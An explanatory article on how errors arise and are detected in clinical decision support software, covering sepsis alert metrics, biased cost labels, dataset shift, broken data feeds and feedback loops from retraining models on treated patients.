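# Errors in clinical decision support systems and feedback among developers, clinicians and regulators

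## What clinical decision support does and how its errors are measured

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations to help with a decision about care. Examples include a warning that two prescribed drugs interact, a score that ranks the patients on a ward by their risk of deteriorating, and a paragraph of advice that a program writes after processing the notes of a visit. Computerized CDS dates from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the early systems as slow to use, poorly connected to other systems and often limited to academic work. Much of today's CDS runs inside the electronic health record, the database that holds a hospital's patient histories, test results and orders, and appears as a prompt on a screen the clinician already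 has open.

The software sometimes warns about a patient who is in no danger, fails to warn about one who is, or recommends the wrong treatment. Whether anyone notices an error and reports it to someone who can fix it depends on the developers who build and maintain the system, the clinicians who use it, and the regulators who oversee medical devices. These groups work in different organisations and see different evidence.

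### Rules, predictive models and language models

The oldest CDS consists of if-then rules that people write by hand. For example, a rule might show a warning if a doctor orders a drug that strengthens the effect of a blood thinner the patient takes. An expert can read such a rule and check it, but somebody has to keep it up to date as medical practice changes.

A predictive model turns patient data into a risk score, such as the chance of sepsis, or a class. The developer fits the model to the records of past patients, each with a recorded outcome (the label), so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting rule, which nobody writes by hand, may combine dozens of measurements in ways that are hard to inspect.

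Some decision support systems use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write advice in free text. One example, AI Consult, is the subject of *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) and responds to what a clinician has documented about a visit. Another, Prof Valmed, searches a curated collection of guidelines and published studies and composes an answer. In 2025 it became the first language model with European approval as a medical device of moderate risk, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. A risk score can be checked against a recorded outcome, but someone has to read and judge written advice because a single paragraph can contain both correct and incorrect statements. The accuracy measures below therefore suit rules and predictive models better than language models.

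### Use in hospitals

CDS built on machine learning is now widely used in the United States, although Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it had yet to reach widespread use. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind and 54% used it for clinical decision support. The paper's table puts the share using predictive AI at 69%, but its text gives 66%, which is also the paper's figure for hospitals using both predictive and generative AI.

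Both numbers are imperfect counts of the systems described above. The 54% is probably too low, because the questionnaire had separate boxes for predicting the risks of inpatients (70% of hospitals), interpreting medical images (55%) and recommending treatments (41%), all of which are decision support in the ordinary sense. The 69% is too high as a measure of machine learning, since it includes older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which grades the severity of illness in intensive care. Comparing these results with earlier years is also difficult. ASTP, the federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their health records in 2024, while the 2025 survey puts that narrower figure at 57%. A change in the questions or in who answered them seems a much likelier explanation than so many hospitals removing their models within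 a year.

Among the surveyed hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the vendor of their health record system and 68% had models from another company. 55% had models they had built themselves, so many hospitals are both users and developers.

### From patient record to clinical action

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early fluids and antibiotics lower the death rate, so hospitals want early warning of it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of a large health-record vendor, generates an alert. Every 15 minutes, the software uses data from the patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold, which each health system chooses, a prompt suggests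 that the clinician consider treatment for sepsis. The clinician acts on the prompt or dismisses it. Many hospitals then mute further alerts about that patient for some hours.

Errors can enter at every step, beginning with the patient's record. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure that patients whose spleen had been removed were vaccinated. The alert depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation had no such entry. The alert could not fire for them, even though its medical rule was sound.

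The score may mislead because the developer fitted the model to patients unlike those the hospital now treats. Even a good score needs a suitable threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the Epic model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. The threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

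*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists interface faults, clashes between alerts, faulty logic and incorrect medical content among the causes of malfunction. Muting alerts can also do harm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell almost to chance. They attribute this to early false alerts suppressing later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

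A clinician can follow a wrong alert or dismiss a correct one. Dismissal becomes more likely with alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many trivial warnings start to dismiss all of them.

A last source of error is the method used to check alerts. Judging whether an alert was right requires deciding whether the patient had sepsis, and no single test establishes this. Wong and colleagues counted a case when the record showed a body-fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a worsening score for organ failure, all within set periods. This label depends partly on what clinicians ordered, so a patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection cannot be counted as a missed case.

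### Sensitivity, specificity and the arithmetic of alerts

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. Both measures group patients by outcome, which nobody knows when the alert appears. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the positive predictive value (PPV) is more useful at the bedside because it starts from the alert. PPV is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to have, the condition.

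Suppose that 40 of 1,000 admissions involve sepsis and that a model has 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity. It flags 24 of the 40 septic patients and misses 16. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 960 patients without sepsis, or about 163. So 24 of the 187 alerts are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 13%. Wong and colleagues measured similar numbers at the University of Michigan, with a sepsis rate of 4.1%, the same sensitivity and specificity, and a PPV of 13%.

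If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis and the model is unchanged, the number of true alerts halves while the number of false alerts barely changes.

| Per 1,000 admissions | 40 with sepsis | 20 with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 24 | 12 |
| Missed cases | 16 | 8 |
| False alerts | about 163 | about 167 |
| PPV | about 13% | about 7% |

In general, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition:

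PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Low prevalence lowers the PPV, though high specificity can make up for it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis, but specificity was 96% and the PPV was 20%. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The model in the example classifies 82% of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify 96% correctly.

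Whether a PPV of 13% is tolerable is a medical question. The example has almost seven false alerts for each true one, so the alerts do more good than harm only if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of about seven false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues express this trade-off as net benefit, which is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true one. Doctors can disagree widely about the weight. For ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer, and a 40% threshold means accepting at most 1.5.

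### Ranking and calibration

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all change with the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

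AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk will have the condition. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would not change the AUROC, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. They conclude that no value of AUROC is enough to call a model useful.

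The figures also depend on whether evaluators count hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. They then assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to a clinician's experience, since alerts arrive one at a time, but it is harsh because it counts an alert nine hours before onset as false.

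### What developers, clinicians and regulators can observe

The developer knows how the system works, which patients' data went into it and how it performed in the developer's own tests. It seldom has the outcomes of patients at the hospitals that bought the system, which stay in each hospital's records. Even the four health systems that cooperated in the study by Wong and colleagues shared no patient data with one another. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three test sites, and the four systems found 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's figures were not far off, but a hospital could not tell from them where in the wider range its own result would fall or how many false alerts its nurses would face. Some developers collect ratings from users, but these record opinions of the advice, not what happened to the patient. Clinicians using AI Consult, for example, gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to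 12.5% of the responses they received.

Clinicians know the patient and may see at once that a score makes no sense, but they can hardly detect error rates from the single cases they see. In the worked example, the chance that ten alerts are all false is about one in four when the PPV is 13% and about one in two when it is 7%. A doctor who gets ten false alarms in a row can therefore infer very little about whether the system has got worse. Missed cases are even harder to notice because they produce no alert.

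A hospital is better placed to measure a system's errors than any one of its clinicians, because it has records of both the alerts and the outcomes. Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated or monitored it after implementation, but their questionnaire answers do not show what they measured or how often.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates CDS that counts as a medical device. It receives reports when somebody suspects that a device has malfunctioned or harmed a patient, and it has long published them in a database called MAUDE. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often a problem occurs or what caused it. Events go unreported, reports contain mistakes, and the device may not have been confirmed as the cause. FDA also lacks information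 on how often each device is used, so ten reports could mean ten errors in a thousand uses or in ten million. In March 2026 FDA launched a combined reporting system and scheduled it to replace MAUDE that May, but its description of the new system includes the same warning about rates. Individual reports can also lack detail. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) covers a study of summary reports, which bundle several events together, and 57% of the reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Most of the events involved high-risk devices, so the figure may not carry over to decision-support software.

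The claim to test is that many errors in CDS become visible only when someone combines these views. The spread of thresholds from 14 to 37 is a small piece of evidence for the claim, since no hospital could have discovered that spread alone. Four health systems found it by running the same analysis and comparing results. But a hospital can find a good deal without outside help by linking its own alerts to its own outcomes, and the more errors such local checks catch, the weaker the claim becomes.

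## Errors from training data and from changes in the hospital

Some errors are present in a decision support system when a hospital installs it, while others begin months or years later, when something in the hospital changes. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 US sites in which an alert did not work as its designers intended. In 37 of them the alert had never worked properly, and in the other 31 it had worked at first and then failed.

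People wrote the rules for those alerts by hand. Predictive models use the same hospital data and can fail in some of the same ways, but they also have faults from their training data. Developers usually take this data from records that hospitals and insurers made for other purposes, such as treatment or billing.

### A label that stands for the wrong thing

A developer can only train a model to predict something that the records contain. No database records how much medical help a patient will need next year, so a developer who wants to predict need has to pick a substitute. If the substitute differs systematically from need, the model reproduces the difference, and testing the model against the same substitute will not reveal it.

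The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with chronic illnesses extra help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues showed that it ranked Black patients too low. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, using diagnoses, procedures, drugs, costs, age and sex, but not race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile entered the programme by default. For those above the 55th percentile, the system showed the primary care doctor information about the patient and a prompt to consider enrolment. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, alongside the patients' health data, which outsiders rarely get.

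The algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health, using the number of active chronic conditions and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

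Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated their need for care. In his testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) attributes the gap in costs to discrimination and barriers to access, and argues that poorer, rural and less-educated patients face the same problem.

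To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the group above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A health system that mainly wants to save money might prefer the cost model, but it would then be running a cost-control programme, and its doctors ought to know that.

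Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the developer after they had finished their analysis. The developer repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put a better version into a later release. The 84% reduction comes from a test on stored data, however, and does not show that any hospital received a corrected product. In February 2024 Obermeyer told the senators, without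 giving a count, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many products that predict cost were still on sale as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs".

The developer could have noticed this error first. It knew that the label was cost, it had the diagnoses of millions of patients, and it confirmed the bias when asked. A doctor met the patients one at a time and could not see the whole ranking. A hospital that checked the scores against the next year's spending would have missed the error, because the two agreed very closely.

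### Past treatment hidden in the outcome

A label can mislead even when it records the outcome the developer wants to predict, because treatment may already have affected that outcome. In the 1990s a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

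Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there had brought their death rate below the average. The pattern in the records was real, but it was dangerous as a guide to who could go home. In symbols, the model estimated

p(death | asthma, usual treatment),

while the decision to send someone home depends on

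p(death | asthma, treatment at home).

The records contained few patients who could show the second quantity, because doctors had avoided creating them.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team decided against using the network on patients because nobody could read its workings, and it might contain the asthma pattern and others like it that nobody had spotted. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of model to similar data. It was about as accurate as the network, but it showed separately how much each characteristic added to a patient's risk. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease, but an expert could see those terms and correct them by hand.

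Clinicians are the most likely to catch this error early, if someone shows them the patterns in the model before the hospital installs it. More testing on past records would not help, because the asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care. A model with the faulty pattern would therefore score better than one without it. Once the model was in use, its errors would appear as deaths among patients sent home.

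### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease itself. Chest X-rays contain many shortcuts. Hospitals use different scanners and image settings, and their technicians place the metal marker for left or right in different spots. Technicians also take portable scanners to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so traces of a portable scanner accompany severe illness even within a single hospital.

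John Zech and colleagues studied the problem in 2018 with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. A neural network could identify which hospital an image came from almost without error. On the combined images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every other image gave an AUROC of 0.86. A pneumonia model trained on this combined set reached 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on the Indiana images.

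Part of that fall may have ordinary causes, such as a different mix of patients or differences in how radiologists describe pneumonia. But the 0.86 shows that a model can do well on pooled data while using little medical information when one hospital has far more disease than another. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) lists differences in scanners, demographics, disease stage and how doctors define the diagnosis among the reasons a model may fail on new patients.

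A shortcut usually first becomes visible at a second hospital, because the feature that helped in the training data is absent or means something else there. A developer with data from several hospitals can simulate this by training on all but one and testing on the one left out. A radiologist who sees only a single image and a score is unlikely to be able to tell whether the score came from the lung or from the marker beside it.

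### Whether such errors persist

These examples are between seven and eleven years old, and developers now build models differently. Recent evidence on whether the errors persist is mostly indirect. Obermeyer (2025), in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, told the US House of Representatives that many of the AI devices FDA had authorised relied on fairly small datasets from a single site, and that their developers had published little about calibration, bias or performance in practice. He added that most current tools were trained on data from patients near academic centres in Boston, Rochester and San Francisco, and that few came with any guarantee that the test data were new to the model.

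A test at a single site cannot reveal a shortcut that works at that site, so such errors can go undetected under these conditions. The conditions do not show how many tools contain such an error. Obermeyer's summary draws on reviews from 2024 and a study of training data from 2020. He co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms, so he has an interest in more testing.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a literature review from October, still names biased datasets, shortcuts and wrong labels as the typical errors of algorithmic decision support, but it cites only one audit for this. All three errors probably persist in some products. Neither author counts them, and the published information about most devices would hardly allow a count.

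### Three kinds of dataset shift

A model that was sound at installation can become wrong because its data change. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, divide these changes into three kinds. Let x stand for the model's inputs, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, and let y stand for the outcome. Let p₀ be the distribution of the data before the model went into use, and p₁ the distribution now. In a slightly simplified notation, the definitions are:

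- Covariate shift: p₁(x) ≠ p₀(x), while p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x)
- Label shift: p₁(y) ≠ p₀(y), while p₁(x | y) = p₀(x | y)
- Concept drift: p₁(y | x) ≠ p₀(y | x), while p₁(x) = p₀(x)

In covariate shift, the patients change, but a patient with given characteristics has the same risk as before. If a hospital opens a ward for the very old, for example, an 85-year-old with a certain pulse and blood count is as likely to develop sepsis as a similar patient was last year, but the hospital now has many more such patients. If the training data contained few people of that age, the model may always have predicted their risk poorly, and its average accuracy falls as their share grows. The hospital's data staff can be the first to notice the shift, and can do so quickly, because they can see the inputs change before anyone knows the patients' outcomes.

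Label shift means that a condition becomes more or less common while its signs stay the same. Dolin and colleagues give the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of patients without flu do. In summer, when 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, 40 of every 1,000 patients have both flu and a fever, and 95 have a fever without flu. A patient with a fever therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of having flu, or about 30%. In winter, when 20% have flu, the figures are 160 and 80, and the chance is 67%. A model fitted to the summer patients would still give 30%.

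Label shift also caused the fall in PPV in the earlier example, where the sepsis rate halved. Clinicians are usually the first to know that a disease has become more common, because they see the waiting room fill up. But they can't tell how far off the model's predicted risks now are without comparing them with outcomes.

In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose a new drug halves the death rate of pneumonia patients. Patients arrive with the same ages, pulses and X-rays as before, but someone whose risk of death would have been 20% now has a risk of 10%, and the model still predicts 20%. Dolin and colleagues list new guidelines and changes in clinical practice among the causes, and the model's own influence on treatment can also cause concept drift.

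Concept drift is the hardest of the three to notice, because the inputs look normal. Measuring it requires linking predictions to later outcomes, which in practice only the hospital can do. Sánchez similarly distinguishes contradictions that a clinician can recognise at the bedside from a slow loss of calibration across many patients. In the review's only example of the latter, a sepsis model, the loss went undetected in routine use.

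Real changes seldom fit one definition. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), so when flu becomes more common, a patient with a fever is more likely to have it. Dolin and colleagues include a change in how common the outcome is among the causes of concept drift, although by their definitions such a change alone is label shift. Statistical tests can compare the data from two periods, but someone still has to find out what happened in the hospital to choose the remedy.

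### Sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 greatly changed hospitals' patient populations within weeks. In April 2020, the University of Michigan turned off the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the data supported the nurses' impression and whether the same thing had happened at other hospitals. They took the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned them by the date of each health system's first COVID-19 case. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6 for every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

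| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% in the six weeks around the first case, and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the jump from 9% to 21% comes from the smaller number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the people who stayed away were mostly healthier than those who remained. If the hospitals had only lost patients who never triggered alerts, 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would have given 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, which lagged behind the drop in patients. Two weeks after the first case, the number of patients had already fallen by almost a third, but there were only about 9% more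 alerts than before the pandemic.

These data don't show whether the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not compare the alerts with outcomes. A hospital full of severely ill people should produce more alerts, so the data are consistent with covariate shift, in which the model correctly flags a sicker group of patients. Concept drift is also plausible, because a high fever and fast breathing now often came from a virus, while many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection. Either way, understaffed nurses received too many alerts.

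The nurses noticed the problem first, and the alert counts confirm it. A hospital could have found it in its own logs within days, but could not tell on its own that other hospitals had it too. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied a good deal among smaller ones.

### Broken data feeds

The data can also shift when the patients have not changed. Laboratories, pharmacies and other departments send results and orders to the health record through data feeds, in which every test and drug has a code. Alerts depend on these codes, so someone in another department who changes a code for a good reason can disable an alert without knowing it exists.

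The cases that Wright and colleagues gathered include many such errors. One laboratory introduced a new version of a thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert meant to suggest the test for patients who had not had one recently then began to appear for patients who had just had it, because its rule looked only for the old code. In another case, the health record switched its internal unit of weight from pounds to kilograms, and rules that used weight in a calculation fired incorrectly. A rule that still converted pounds to kilograms, for example, would treat a 70-kilogram adult as weighing 32 kilograms, so a normal drug dose would seem more than twice as high as it should be. Some laboratory systems also sent text such as "specimen hemolyzed", which means that the blood sample was damaged, to a rule written for numbers.

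New codes caused 10 of the 68 malfunctions, and changes in the values or units behind an existing code caused 6. At one medical centre, a rule reminded doctors to check the blood level of carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy. When the pharmacy added a new brand, Equetro, to its dictionary, nobody added it to the rule, so doctors whose patients took Equetro received no reminder. Replacing a whole coding system creates this risk for every rule that uses the old codes. When US hospitals moved to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9, and any rule that still used the old code would miss new diagnoses.

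Codes for how a patient takes a drug cause similar problems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, including both false alerts and missing ones. A common cause was a list of codes that wrongly included routes by which the drug does not act on the whole body.

The most detailed evidence on how long such errors last comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions in the hospital's health record system. They had access to the source code and logs because the hospital's own organisation had built the system. For each malfunction, they used the periods before and after it to estimate how many alerts a working system would have produced, then compared that estimate with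 the actual number.

| What happened | Effect | Duration | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code for amiodarone, a heart drug, changed from 40 to 7099 | No reminder of thyroid tests for new users of the drug | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Someone added two empty conditions to a rule on lead tests | No reminder for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers plotted alert counts |
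| A software upgrade changed how the program handled variables | Reminders for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once |
| A drug classification service failed after a restart | Advice to start aspirin or similar drugs for patients already on them | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

These figures count alerts, and the same alert can appear many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected is far lower than the totals. Even so, the two silent errors and the two noisy ones differ greatly. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test, an error that was obvious without statistics.

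The amiodarone error was much harder to notice. Patients who already took the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients became due for a reminder only after a year on the drug, so the error had no effect for the first year. The number of reminders then declined slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones replaced them. One of the researchers discovered the error by chance when he chose this alert to demonstrate the system and it failed to appear for the test patients. His team fixed it the next day.

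The case of the lead test shows how hard it can be to reconstruct an error even with full access. Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule, but the log had no entry for this one, and an automatic log did not work properly. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the two stray conditions, which concerned the child's sex and smoking status. Somebody had later removed the conditions, again without recording it. Perhaps an employee had opened the wrong rule.

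Users discover by far the most malfunctions, and reported 37 of the 68. In a separate survey by Wright and colleagues, 24 of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, said they had found malfunctions through users' reports, and only 6 through reviewing reports on alert performance. The sample was small, and it was not representative because it consisted of members of a professional mailing list who chose to answer. But 27 of the 29 had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident that their hospital would catch them all.

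Relying on users to report errors makes missing alerts harder to detect than unwanted ones. Of the 68 alerts, 33 appeared when they should not have and 18 failed to appear when they should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because most of the cases came from interviews and a survey, and people can only describe malfunctions they know about. To compensate, the researchers searched alert logs at some sites and found several previously unknown malfunctions. In one case, a connection fault stopped all advice about imaging orders for four days. The number of alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, but no one complained, and it was automated monitoring that detected the fault.

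Even complaints did not always reach the people who could act on them. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about the malfunctions, but the hospital's safety leaders and the software's developers were mostly unaware of them and were surprised at how often they happened. Clinicians are usually the first to notice a false alert, but a missing alert may go unnoticed unless someone is counting the alerts.

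### What carries over to learned models

Wright and colleagues studied rules, so it would be a mistake to apply their percentages to predictive models. But a model that uses the same feeds is exposed to some of the same causes. New codes, changed values, failures of outside services, software defects and faults in moving content from a test system to the live one account for 37 of the 68 cases, and all of these arise in the systems around the rule.

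Another 25 cases were mistakes in designing a rule or entering it into the software, such as an age limit of 10 instead of 16. A fitted model has no hand-written medical logic to get wrong, but its developer still has to specify which patients, inputs and label to use. The choice of cost as the label was a design mistake of this kind.

Losing an input is likely to affect a rule and a predictive model differently. A rule often stops firing or fires for everyone, so the number of daily alerts changes abruptly. A predictive model combines many inputs and usually has a way to handle missing ones, such as filling in a typical value. Suppose a laboratory renames its test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis, and the model fills the gap with a normal result. The model still scores every patient, but the scores of the sickest patients are somewhat too low. A few of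 them no longer pass the alert threshold, and the total number of alerts may hardly change.

Clinicians are also less able to report faults in a learned model than faults in a rule. A mammogram recommended for a baby boy is obviously wrong, but a sepsis alert for a patient without sepsis is routine when about seven out of eight alerts are false. The Michigan nurses noticed a change in a learned model because the volume of alerts jumped. A fault that lowers some scores and raises others would give them no comparable change to report. These are inferences from how rules and models work, and a collection of model malfunctions as careful as the one for rules could prove them wrong.

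When a data feed breaks because the laboratory renamed a test or the pharmacy added a brand, the department that made the change is in a position to know first. But it often lacks a list of the rules and models that depend on the old code. Wright and colleagues recommend that hospitals tell all their decision support teams about such changes and use tools that trace which rules a changed code will affect. A hospital can include an outside vendor's model in such a list only if the vendor discloses the model's inputs.

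## When predictions change the treatment and the data

Hospitals change for many reasons unrelated to their software, such as a pandemic or a renamed laboratory test, but a predictive model can also cause change. When a doctor treats a patient because of an alert, the treatment may alter the outcome that the model predicted, an effect researchers call performativity. Treatment also distorted the pneumonia records from the 1990s, but those doctors acted on their own knowledge. When treatment depends on the model's score, an error can grow each time the developer updates the model.

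### How a successful alert comes to look false

Suppose a model flags 1,000 ward patients as likely to deteriorate, and 300 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors examine the flagged patients, treat those who seem to need it, and prevent 200 of the 300 cases. The hospital's records show 1,000 alerts and 100 deteriorations, so the measured positive predictive value is 10%, although it would have been 30% if nobody had acted. The model still ranks patients by their untreated risk as accurately as before, but the 200 prevented cases look the same as false alarms in the records.

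Measured sensitivity falls too. If the model also missed 200 patients who deteriorated, it found 300 of the 500 patients at risk, a sensitivity of 60%. But treatment prevented deterioration in 200 of those 300, so the records include only 300 patients who deteriorated. The model flagged 100 of them, which gives a measured sensitivity of 33%.

In general, let r be the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without extra treatment, and let e be the share of those cases that treatment prevents. Then

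measured PPV = r × (1 − e).

Here that is 0.30 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.10. A much worse model with r = 0.10, whose alerts lead to no useful treatment, also has a measured PPV of 10%. A developer who receives only scores and outcomes cannot tell these two cases apart. The doctors know whom they treated, but seldom know which of those patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) concluded in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to get worse. They warned that refitting the model may not be the best response.

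The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A hospital may be more willing to readmit someone from the emergency department because the model had classed that person as high-risk. Sepsis alerts probably have the same problem, because a doctor may respond to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used.

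### Retraining on the changed records

A hospital that sees the PPV fall from 30% to 10% may ask the developer to retrain the model on recent data. In those data, patients like the 1,000 deteriorated 10% of the time, so the new model gives them a risk of about 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the alerts stop. Doctors no longer give the extra treatment, and 300 of the next 1,000 such patients deteriorate. The 10% figure was right for patients who had an alert and the treatment that followed, but the new model applies it to patients who get neither. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem, in which replacing a score that already drives treatment leads to miscalibrated predictions.

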